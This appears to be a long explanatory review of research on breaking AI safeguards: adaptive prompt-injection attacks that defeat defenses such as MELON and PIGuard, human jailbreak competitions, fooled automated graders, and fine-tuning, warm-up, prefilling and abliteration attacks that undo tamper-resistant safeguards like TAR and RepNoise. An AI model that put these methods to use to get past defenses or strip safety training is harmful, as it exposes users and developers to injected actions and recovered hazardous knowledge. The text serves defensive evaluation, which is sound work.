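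The remaining two defenses, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON runs an assistant twice, once with the user's request and once with a request to summarize the material the assistant has retrieved. If both runs try to take the same action, such as sending an email, the instruction probably came from the material rather than the user, so MELON reports an injection.

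All the attacks follow one loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the best and updates the search before proposing more. Nasr and colleagues automated this loop in three ways:

- The gradient attack swaps individual tokens (words or pieces of words) in the direction that makes the forbidden response likelier. They used it only against RPO.
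- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training writes an attempt, sees the response and the score, and tries again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions on a test case, training adjusts the attacker's weights to favour what scored well. The attacker also gets the method section of the paper that proposed the defense.
- The search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts and has Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them, eight candidates at a time, for up to 800 queries. Another model marks each attempt from 1 to 10, because a plain pass or fail would not show which failures were promising.

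People carried out the same loop by hand in a competition described below.

Most of the prompt-injection tests used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an assistant handles emails, bookings and messages. The table compares the fixed, hand-written attack that comes with AgentDojo with the search attack. The 2 per cent for Meta SecAlign is the figure its authors reported, and Nasr and colleagues measured the rest.

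| Defense | Family | Model | Fixed attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Added text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | Its own 70B model | 2% | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden information | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% |

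PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76 per cent of cases without any information about how the defense worked. With details of the design, the search soon produced injections containing a condition that made them harmless whenever the task was to summarize, and its success rate rose to 95 per cent.

The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against RPO 98 per cent of the time and against Circuit Breakers and StruQ every time. Data Sentinel's creators had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the same reinforcement-learning attack got past it every time and made the model do a different task from the one it was given. The model did that task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

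### Why fixed prompt lists misled

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense installed. Any new defense tested on that model with that attack would have received a perfect score, even if it did nothing. The search attack succeeded on the undefended model 75 per cent of the time. The 1 per cent figure for Spotlighting on the Meta SecAlign model is low for a similar reason, since the fixed attack succeeded on that model only 5 per cent of the time even without Spotlighting.

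Developers also tend to train their defenses on public lists of known attacks and hope that the model will generalize, but attackers can write something unlike anything on the list. Many of the texts that got past the filters looked like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary mail.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much a single fixed attempt can miss. They wrote 21 scenarios in which an attacking model controls part of what a defending model reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for 945 contests in all. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see how earlier attempts had gone, while the defender started afresh each time. Jain and colleagues then scored the same transcripts twice:

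| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3 to 19.0 per cent.

Part of this increase comes from trying more often. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance, the probability of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14 per cent, which is not far from Gemini's result. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios, giving every attacker 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers who could not won none. The sample is small, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so learning from the defender clearly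 mattered in those scenarios. The setup favours the attacker in that the defender does not remember earlier rounds. In another control, giving the defender that memory cut the attackers' success rate from 57 to 31 per cent.

They also replayed successful attacks word for word, which worked again in 67 per cent of trials on the same model but in only 12 per cent on a different model. Prompts that fooled one model are therefore a weak test of another.

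Testing a defense with a generic attack algorithm is better than using a list of attacks, but it can also mislead. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on assistants built from two small open models. One defense was a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable. A standard gradient attack produces gibberish, and the filter caught 65 per cent of it. When Zhan and colleagues switched to an attack that also keeps its text readable, the filter caught 1 per cent. With the filter in place, the generic attack succeeded 22 to 24 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and the adapted attack succeeded 61 to 76 per cent of the time. Another defense, a trained detector, caught 61 per cent of plain injections, but when the attack was adapted to evade it,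 it caught 1 per cent on one model and 10 per cent on the other.

Zhan and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time against each of the eight defenses. However, the attackers had full access to the weights of models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they did not test combinations of defenses. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that attacks tuned on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. Attacks run directly against GPT-5 succeeded about 5 per cent of the time, though at least one of four independent attempts succeeded in 30 per cent of cases. Zhan and colleagues' results are good evidence about how to test a defense, but weaker evidence of how easily someone could attack a leading commercial model.

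### What human attackers find

Nasr and colleagues recruited more than 500 people for their competition and offered $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote a text, watched the assistant read it and act, and tried again. Shorter attacks earned more points. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defense was in place.

The competition and the search attack shared 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. This compares many people with a single run of a program, and more runs would probably have raised the program's success rate. Of the three people who attempted all 29 combinations, one did better than the search, succeeding in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse.

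Most submissions failed. Against MELON, between 0.0 and 2.4 per cent of them worked, depending on the model. This is consistent with the 100 per cent figure, which counts a case as broken if anyone breaks it. The competition's own scoring was also stricter than the main comparison's, because the assistant had to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's. Rates per submission depend heavily on who enters and how often they resubmit, so a competition is a poor way to estimate how often attacks succeed, though it can show that an attack exists. With one Gemini model, for example, attacks succeeded more often with Spotlighting than without it (44 against 29 per cent), a difference that is hard to attribute to the defense.

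*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with a smaller group and tighter rules, run by Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing to model developers. Experienced testers had 30 minutes per attempt to get a defended chatbot to produce one of 240 harmful responses, and up to three testers worked on each response. They saw only the chat window but could hold a conversation, whereas the six automated attacks used for comparison could each send only one message.

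| Defense | People | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (its creators' figure) |

RR is the technique behind Circuit Breakers. Successful attacks took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, and about 92 per cent of them needed more than one message. The study replaced programs with people and single messages with conversations, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. This hardly matters for a reader of the original papers, because real users can do both. CYGNET did better than RR against automated attacks but worse against people, so the ranking of defenses depended on the attacker.

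By autumn 2026 the advantage of human attackers had shrunk. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks recorded in Gray Swan's large public prompt-injection competition succeed less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models. Once recorded, though, even the best human attacks become another fixed list, which is not adapted to the model being tested.

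### Automated graders can be fooled

An attack that searches for a high score may get one without achieving its goal. Nasr and colleagues saw this with StruQ. The attacker was supposed to make the model say a particular phrase, and the score measured how likely the model was to produce it. In one setup the attacker could also choose the phrase, and it learned to repeat a string many times. This scored highly because language models tend to continue a repetition, so the score was not evidence about the defense.

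Jailbreak studies that rely on a model to judge responses run the same risk, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. Their competition used a program that inspected what the assistant did. Such a program is harder to fool than a model judge, but it made mistakes, and human judges had to rule on appeals. Li, Han and colleagues went further and counted a jailbreak only if the tester, a separate human reviewer and a GPT-4o classifier all accepted it.

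Checks of this kind remove false successes but don't find real ones that the grader missed, so the resulting figures are more likely to be too low than too high. Jain and colleagues report errors in both directions from their simple rule-based checks. These can miss a secret that the model reveals while refusing to reveal it, and can count an attack as successful when the model approves code it had already repaired.

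### Three objections

Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defense works, not how much effort it takes to break. That is their reply to the objection that real attackers don't have the resources of an AI company. Their figures suggest that the effort was often small anyway. In the searches that succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard.

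The search got more feedback than many attackers would, including the filter's confidence score. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that saw only how often an injection worked, did not know which defense was in place, and had six rounds to improve. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but this attacker succeeded 28 per cent of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded only 4.6 per cent of the time. An attacker with little feedback and few rounds can therefore disprove a claim of near-perfect protection, although the defense may still stop most attempts.

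One objection is that a defense can be useful without being secure. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which can stop unsophisticated attackers. In the competition, for example, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting and PIGuard reduced the search attack's success rate from 75 per cent to just under 50. This seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that defenses based on added text offer no improvement over an undefended model, though results varied a lot between runs and each case was run only once.

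PIGuard, which gave only partial protection, also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 to 39 per cent. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what an attacker could do with one successful attack. A filter that stops most attempts may be enough for a shopping assistant, but not for an assistant that can move money, especially since anyone who finds a working attack can share it.

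The attackers also had possible conflicts of interest. Nasr and colleagues included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build protections into their own models and might benefit if other people's add-on defenses looked weak. Five of the fourteen had also helped write CaMeL, a competing defense. The team left CaMeL and similar designs out of the tests, saying that the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. That reason is sound, but it left a defense by some of the attackers untested while twelve others were attacked. The model trained to carry out attacks also started from a closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat that part exactly.

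Other groups have reached conclusions similar to those of *The Attacker Moves Second*. Zhan and colleagues, mostly at the University of Illinois, had broken eight defenses before that paper appeared, and they published their code. The *AutoDojo* team comes from three American universities and also released its code. Two of its members had helped create PIGuard, so they had no incentive to make it look bad. In *PISmith* (2026), a third group trained an attacker against eight defenses and found that none both resisted it and let the model do its ordinary work well.

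### Defenses that have held so far

The defenses with the best record assume that an injection may fool the model, and they limit what the model can then do rather than try to recognise the attack. CaMeL works out a plan from the user's request before the assistant reads anything untrusted, so a planted instruction cannot add a step. It also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks this before an action takes effect. Progent checks every action against a list of permissions drawn up for the task. If the user asked for a summary of emails, the list would not include making a payment, so Progent would block one even if an email had fooled the model.

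CaMeL and Progent both date from 2025 and have since faced outside attackers. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defenses. Progent also held up well, with attacks succeeding 7.7 per cent of the time on GPT-4o mini, compared with 52.4 per cent without a defense. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent on a small open model. It cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written specifically for Progent did no better, at 2.6 per cent. They tried only one hand-written attack template and describe the result as a single small data point. Nobody has yet attacked either defense nearly as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked the other twelve.

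These designs also restrict what an assistant can do. On four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested, CaMeL reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks more than any other defense did. Planning in advance is especially hard when a user says something like "do everything on my to-do list", because the plan then depends on text that an attacker may have written. Progent had a smaller effect, reducing the completion rate by at most 7 percentage points.

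The evidence for defenses that first appeared in 2026 is thinner. ROPE, which traces the origin of sensitive data much as CaMeL does, did well in *AutoDojo*, but four of ROPE's five authors were also on the *AutoDojo* team, so the test was not independent. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter written in ordinary code, which checks each response before the user sees it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks, while every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Such a filter helps keep known secrets from leaking, which is a much narrower job than stopping an assistant from taking a harmful action.

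Gemini 4 Argon has one of the strongest results of any model, although the testers worked for its developer. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind switched off all protections outside the model and set 16 cooperating AI agents to attack it in each of 100 scenarios. Within 150 queries, Argon resisted in at least 99 per cent of scenarios when older Gemini models attacked it, and in 87 per cent when the attacker was Argon itself. With the full budget of 320 queries, its resistance to Argon's attacks fell to 66 per cent. A test that used only the older attackers would have made Argon look almost unbreakable. The attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so Argon might have refused more often if the goals had been plainly malicious.

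## Repeat tests of tamper-resistant language models

Tampering changes a model itself, unlike most attacks on chatbots and assistants, which change what the model reads. In 2024 two research groups published RepNoise and TAR, methods meant to make the safeguards of open-weight models survive tampering. That December, outside researchers Qi, Wei and colleagues reported repeating the two groups' own tests on the models the groups had released. They reproduced the published numbers, then showed that small changes to the tests made both defenses fail (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

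### How RepNoise is meant to work

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called representations, and passes them through its layers. Training a model to refuse leaves much of the harmful material in these representations, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal. *Representation Noising* (2024), by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, proposed to scramble the representations of harmful text so that an attacker would have little left to recover. RepNoise trains the model to minimise

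L(harmless) − α · L(harmful) + β · KL(z, noise)

L is the ordinary loss for predicting text. The first term keeps the model good at harmless tasks, and the second makes it worse at producing harmful answers. The third measures the distance between Gaussian noise and z, the model's representations of harmful text. Minimising it pushes those representations towards noise in every layer. The constants α and β set the relative weights of the terms.

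The threat model covers attackers who have the weights and use only fine-tuning. According to Qi and colleagues' summary, Rosati and colleagues reported that a protected version of Llama 2 still refused over 90 per cent of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Rosati and colleagues also warned that an attacker could break the defense with a high learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more.

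### TAR's two stages

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates tampering attacks during training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used it mainly to restrict a model's weapons-related knowledge, which they measured with the WMDP benchmark. They also built a version that protects a model's refusals of harmful requests.

The first stage, Random Mapping, resembles RepNoise. It gives each token of dangerous text a fixed random vector r and trains the model's representation h to point the same way:

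minimise E[1 − cos(h, r)] + L(harmless)

This stage alone lowered the biology score of Llama 3 8B to 27.3 per cent, little better than guessing, but the score averaged 61.6 per cent after fine-tuning attacks.

The second stage is meant to make the low score last. Each round has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the current model for 64 steps, usually on dangerous text, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, measure how well the attacked model predicts other dangerous text.
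3. Calculate which change to the weights would make those predictions worse.
4. Return to the weights from before the attack and apply that change, together with one that preserves harmless abilities.

TAR repeats this for 750 rounds. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where L_TR is low if the attack has failed and L_retain is low if harmless abilities are intact. Mądry's adversarial training for images has the same structure, except that here the attacker changes the weights instead of the pixels.

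Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the model 64 steps later takes too much compute. TAR therefore treats the attack's change to the weights, δ, as fixed and uses the gradient at the attacked weights, θ + δ, as an estimate of the gradient at θ.

An obvious choice for L_TR would reward the defender whenever the attacker's loss is high. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered quickly. They chose entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over all possible next tokens:

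H = −Σ p log p

H is highest when the model assigns every token the same probability. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its maximum H is log(128,256), or about 11.76. TAR is designed to keep H high throughout the simulated attack.

In August 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguard even with thousands of fine-tuning steps. They had tested it against 28 adversaries, meaning 28 combinations of training data and settings, with attacks of up to 5,000 steps. These were their scores on WMDP's biology questions:

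| Model | Before the attacks | Average after the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama 3 8B | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 57.7% |
| TAR | 24.0% | 31.3% |

### The same attack, run five times

Fine-tuning normally presents the training examples in random order. A number called the seed determines that order, and runs with different seeds can produce quite different models. The code for testing RepNoise turned shuffling off, so every run gave the same result.

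Qi and colleagues kept the original model, code, training data, settings and harmfulness classifier. They reproduced the published result with data shuffling off, then turned shuffling on and ran each attack with five seeds. At two of the three learning rates in the original tests, the most successful of the five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as an attacked model without RepNoise.

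They did the same with three of the attacks from the TAR paper. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third brought the biology score back to about 45 per cent. Those results fell within the range of the five new runs, but the highest score for each attack was more than 60 per cent.

Suppose that an attack succeeds in 30 per cent of runs. A tester who runs it once will see it fail 70 per cent of the time. Over five independent runs, the probability of at least one success is

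1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

An attacker can run the attack five times, check each model and keep the best one, so 83 per cent is the more relevant figure. Even five failures in a row would be weak evidence of safety, because an attack that works 45 per cent of the time would still fail five times in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, had meant to shuffle the data. In the version of their paper published at ICLR 2025, they explain that a widely used software library had replaced their random seeds with a default one, so the test attacks used only data orders that had already come up while they were training the defense. After fixing the fault, they also found that the outcome of a 1,000-step attack varied with the order of the data.

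A Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), supports this result. Zhang found that TAR improved resistance, but that the same attack could succeed from one starting point and fail from another.

### A standard trainer

Both teams had written their own programs for the fine-tuning attacks. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a standard trainer from Hugging Face, whose software many developers use. The attacks became more consistent against both RepNoise and TAR, and they did as much damage to the model defended by RepNoise as to the undefended one.

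A fault in the RepNoise program may explain part of the difference. An attacker wants the model to learn the harmful answers, but the program also trained it to predict the questions and the padding, filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long. Some of the attack's training therefore went into predicting filler.

Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3 per cent of RepNoise's test questions appeared in both the data used to train the defense and the data used to attack it. The first overlap could make the defense look better than it is, and the second could do the same for the attack, so the direction of the bias in the published result isn't clear. They kept the overlap in their main tests to change the original tests as little as possible. Their results are therefore a fair challenge to the original claim, though the exact scores may differ on new questions.

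### A gentler start to training

The TAR model had a weakness that the choice of trainer doesn't explain. Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss during two of the original attacks and found that it rose sharply in the first few steps because the gradients there were extremely large. They suspect the resulting updates damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer the questions.

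A model with a single weight w shows how this can happen. Let the attacker's loss be 500w², which has its minimum at w = 0 and a gradient of 1,000w, and let w start at 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step overshoots the minimum and moves w to 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9, where the loss is 81 times as large. With a learning rate of 0.0005, the first step moves w to 0.5, and the loss falls to a quarter of its starting value.

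Developers routinely avoid such jumps with a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts near zero and rises over the first steps. One of the original attacks on TAR already had a short warm-up. Qi and colleagues lengthened it and let the learning rate fall gradually afterwards. The spike largely disappeared, and the attack recovered most of the lost biology score in every run with about the same amount of computation.

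This is similar to gradient masking in image classifiers. TAR had made the standard way of searching for an attack unreliable, but the weights the attacker wanted were still easy to reach. Tamirisa and colleagues had used entropy in the hope of avoiding a similar problem, in which the defense disrupts only the start of an attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues instead interpret the high loss as evidence that the training worked as intended. They cite a 1,000-step attack on their model in which the loss never fell below 7 and the entropy stayed close to its maximum for about the first 200 steps. They also report that whenever TAR kept the biology score low after an attack, the model did badly on other subjects too, and they reply that preserving those abilities is the attacker's problem. This reply doesn't account for the gentler attack, which recovered the biology score and so clearly did not ruin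 the model.

Testers can miss this kind of damage if they measure a model only before and after an attack. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing open-weight models, tracks safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned TAR on the harmless biology texts that its makers had chosen as material the model should retain. This restored much of the WMDP score, another sign that the knowledge was still in the model. With RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions.

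### A different prompt

Exploiting one weakness of TAR required no change to the model's weights. The standard WMDP test gives the model each question as plain text and scores only the letter most likely to start its response. The first released TAR model scored about 25 per cent on the test's biology questions, no better than guessing.

Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama 3's usual chat format. The model then tended to answer in sentences instead of starting with a letter, so GPT-4o and, separately, human readers identified which option each response chose. The score rose above 45 per cent with either method. Even without the chat format, adding the marker that normally opens a text raised the score under the standard method from 24.0 to 39.8 per cent.

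The undefended model scored about 71 per cent on the standard test, so TAR had still made much of the knowledge harder to extract. But anyone chatting with the defended model in the usual way could have extracted more than readers would expect from the published score, because the test had partly measured whether the model could respond in the expected format.

The cause was a mistake in the training data. A set of ordinary conversations, meant to preserve the model's general abilities, contained a lot of biology that TAR was supposed to suppress. Tamirisa and colleagues removed this material and released a second model after Qi and colleagues had finished testing the first. The second model scored between 24 and 28 per cent in all four combinations of chat format and opening marker, and reading its full answers no longer raised the score. At the TAR team's request, Qi and colleagues used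 the second model for their main results, including the repeated runs and the longer warm-up.

### Side effects

A safeguard for an open-weight model is useful only if the model can still do other work. Tamirisa and colleagues had checked this mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which TAR cost about ten percentage points. Qi and colleagues added other tests and found much larger losses:

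| Test | Undefended | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests fulfilled) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

These figures favor TAR. The models were sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so Qi and colleagues tried two versions of the prompt and reported the better score.

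The models often produced nonsense when they had to write more than a few words. MMLU hardly detects this because the tester only compares the probabilities of four answer letters, whereas GSM8K requires several lines of working. The second model also often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?", and did so more than the first. Correcting the training data had closed the gap that the chat format exposed, but it made the model somewhat less useful to legitimate users.

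The last row of the table, on safety, shows that both TAR models complied with general harmful requests more often than the original Llama 3 did. WMDP scores alone would not have revealed this. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have made the model forget part of its earlier refusal training.

### Averages and worst cases

The headline figure for TAR was an average over all 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of them were variations of the same attack on the same data. Only two used low-rank fine-tuning, and both largely broke the safeguard.

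Suppose that two of 28 attacks bring the score back to 60 per cent and the other 26 leave it at 25 per cent. The average is

(2 × 60 + 26 × 25) / 28 = 27.5 per cent

which is barely above guessing. But the attacker only needs one of the two attacks that work, so the score that matters is 60 per cent.

The published version of the TAR paper gives the score for each attack, so a reader can do this calculation with real numbers. Tamirisa and colleagues had by then reduced the list to 26 attacks of 500 steps each. The biology scores after the attacks were:

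| Score after the attack | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| 24 to 30% | 18 |
| 43 to 44% | 2 |
| 52 to 68% | 6 |

The 26 scores averaged 35.2 per cent, with a worst case of 68 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the undefended model. Ten more attacks that left the score at 25 per cent would have lowered the average to about 32 per cent without making the model safer. Each score is an average over three seeds, so a single run may have scored above 68 per cent.

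The six most successful attacks also fit Qi and colleagues' explanation. Two used low-rank fine-tuning, two repeatedly lowered the learning rate during the attack, and two used a much smaller learning rate than the others, reaching 60 and 61 per cent.

TAR looked better in the other two subjects. No attack raised the chemistry score above 38 per cent or the cybersecurity score above 36 per cent, compared with 47.8 and 46.4 per cent for the undefended model. Outsiders have tested these results much less, because the TAR team had released only the biology model when Qi and colleagues did their work.

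### What TAR's makers did next

Tamirisa and colleagues made the outside tests possible by publishing their code and model. Their original paper already reported the worst result, that low-rank fine-tuning largely broke TAR, although they left this out of their main claim. They also discussed the problems with their critics, whom they thank in the published paper.

They also narrowed the claim. In the abstract of the final version, from February 2025, they changed "thousands of steps" to "hundreds of steps" and wrote that progress on tamper resistance is possible, where they had earlier called it a tractable problem. The paper describes the contaminated data and the problem with the seeds.

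The abstract still makes the narrower claim that attackers cannot remove the safeguard with hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, but six of the paper's own 500-step attacks recovered scores of 52 to 68 per cent. It would be more accurate to say that TAR resisted most of the full fine-tuning attacks its makers tried, at the learning rates they had trained it against.

TAR's resistance also seems to depend heavily on which attacks its developers include in training. An earlier version had failed against attacks that fine-tuned the model on a mixture of harmless and dangerous data. Tamirisa and colleagues added a similar attack to the training, and the average score after the mixed attacks fell from 58.7 to 29.7 per cent. They see this as a sign that developers can fix known weaknesses. That may be right, but developers cannot fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

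TAR still appeared to offer some protection in the repeat tests. After the corrections, its average of 35.2 per cent was far below RMU's 64.9 per cent on the same 26 attacks. An attacker who uses the wrong settings will fail and may give up. Qi and colleagues accept that such defenses can make attacks harder, and ask their developers to specify which attacks. They compare this to the ratings for safes, one of which certifies only that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

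Qi and colleagues' own tests cover two defenses, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The team included Carlini and Milad Nasr, who had helped break many earlier defenses, but it stayed within the original threat models, checked its reconstructions of the two methods with their developers and published its code. The evidence is therefore strong that the original tests overstated how well both defenses worked. It is still unclear how well a better version of TAR would work on a much larger model, and Tamirisa and colleagues say the method needs so much computation that it is hard to scale up.

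### SEAM and attacks without fine-tuning

A later defense, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), by Yuhui Wang, Rongyi Zhu and Ting Wang, describes how it ties harmful and harmless tasks together. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss on harmful text and g₂ the gradient of the loss on harmless text. An attacker who takes a small step of size η against g₁ changes the harmless loss by about

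−η · (g₁ · g₂)

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the loss on harmless text goes up. SEAM trains the model to make these gradients as opposed as possible. It also raises the loss on harmful text in advance, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way.

RepNoise, TAR and SEAM were all designed on the assumption that the attacker would fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two attacks that involve no training. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's response. Abliteration edits the model to remove an internal signal associated with refusing. Both methods were already well known, but according to Kuo and colleagues, nobody had systematically tested them against these defenses.

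They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and harmful prompts from BeaverTails, the question set on which Rosati and colleagues had tested RepNoise. The attack success rates were:

| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

SEAM made the model refuse more often when nobody attacked it, but offered little protection against abliteration. TAR did much better, which is surprising because its makers designed it only against fine-tuning. Its protection was uneven, though, and on a small Gemma model it reduced abliteration's success rate from 93 to 76 per cent.

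In the abliteration figures, a prompt counts as broken if any of 96 variants of the edit worked. An attacker who had to choose one variant beforehand by trying them on other prompts would still have succeeded 58 per cent of the time against SEAM, but only 6 per cent against TAR.

Even so, 26 per cent may be too favourable to TAR. Kuo and colleagues ran another comparison with a different judge model and a different selection of BeaverTails prompts. In that one, abliteration succeeded 83 per cent of the time against TAR and 99 per cent against the undefended model. They do not explain the difference between the two TAR figures. TAR did better than SEAM and the undefended model in both comparisons, but how much better clearly depends on the prompts, the judge or both.

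The TAR model had also lost more of its general ability. It scored 47.4 per cent on MMLU, compared with 63.0 per cent for SEAM and 68.0 per cent for the undefended model. Kuo and colleagues trained the TAR and SEAM models themselves, and for TAR they simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps instead of 64, so TAR's developers might have got a better result.

The claims made for SEAM and TAR concerned fine-tuning, so these attacks do not refute them. The published TAR paper explicitly excludes jailbreaks. But someone who has downloaded a model can choose any attack, and will probably try the easy ones first. Kuo and colleagues argue that a model has usually learned harmful material before its safety training, so an attacker only needs to stop it from refusing. Their results therefore apply to the version of TAR that protects refusals. They did not test whether abliteration restores the WMDP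 score of the version that suppresses knowledge.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML in 2026, reaches a similar conclusion from tests of three open-weight models, including a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Combining malicious instructions with prefilling substantially increased the share of harmful responses, as did edits that remove refusal. The paper recommends that developers test prompts, internal representations and weights before releasing a model.

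Kuo and colleagues also compared several defenses under a fine-tuning attack in which one training example in ten was harmful. The attack succeeded 76.6 per cent of the time on the undefended model, 75.8 per cent with RepNoise, 73.4 per cent with SEAM and 50.4 per cent with TAR. They then added their own defense, ART, which simulates abliteration during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. With TAR and ART together, fine-tuning succeeded 43 per cent of the time and abliteration 67 per cent. So far, only Kuo and colleagues have tested that combination.

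## Experiments on whether unlearning removes knowledge

RepNoise and TAR were designed to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. Unlearning is supposed to be simpler: it removes the dangerous knowledge from the model, so a jailbreak can't draw it out. But a model that scores low on a test of that knowledge may have only stopped using it. If the knowledge is still in the weights, anyone who downloads them can look for a way to recover it.

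According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), psychologists have long distinguished stored information from accessible information, and from the late 1980s researchers found that training neural networks on unrelated associations could restore forgotten ones.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave an exact definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that it dated from 1949 instead, and that a model had learned this from otherwise similar data. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody can tell from the resulting weights which year the model once knew. In symbols,

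I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method. I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate it directly for a large model, so researchers attack the model and see what comes back.

### How RMU works

Many of these experiments include RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method that Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark. RMU needs a "forget set" of hazardous text and a "retain set" of text the model should still handle normally, for which they used Wikipedia articles. It trains the model to minimise

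‖h(hazardous) − c · u‖² + α · ‖h(harmless) − h₀(harmless)‖²

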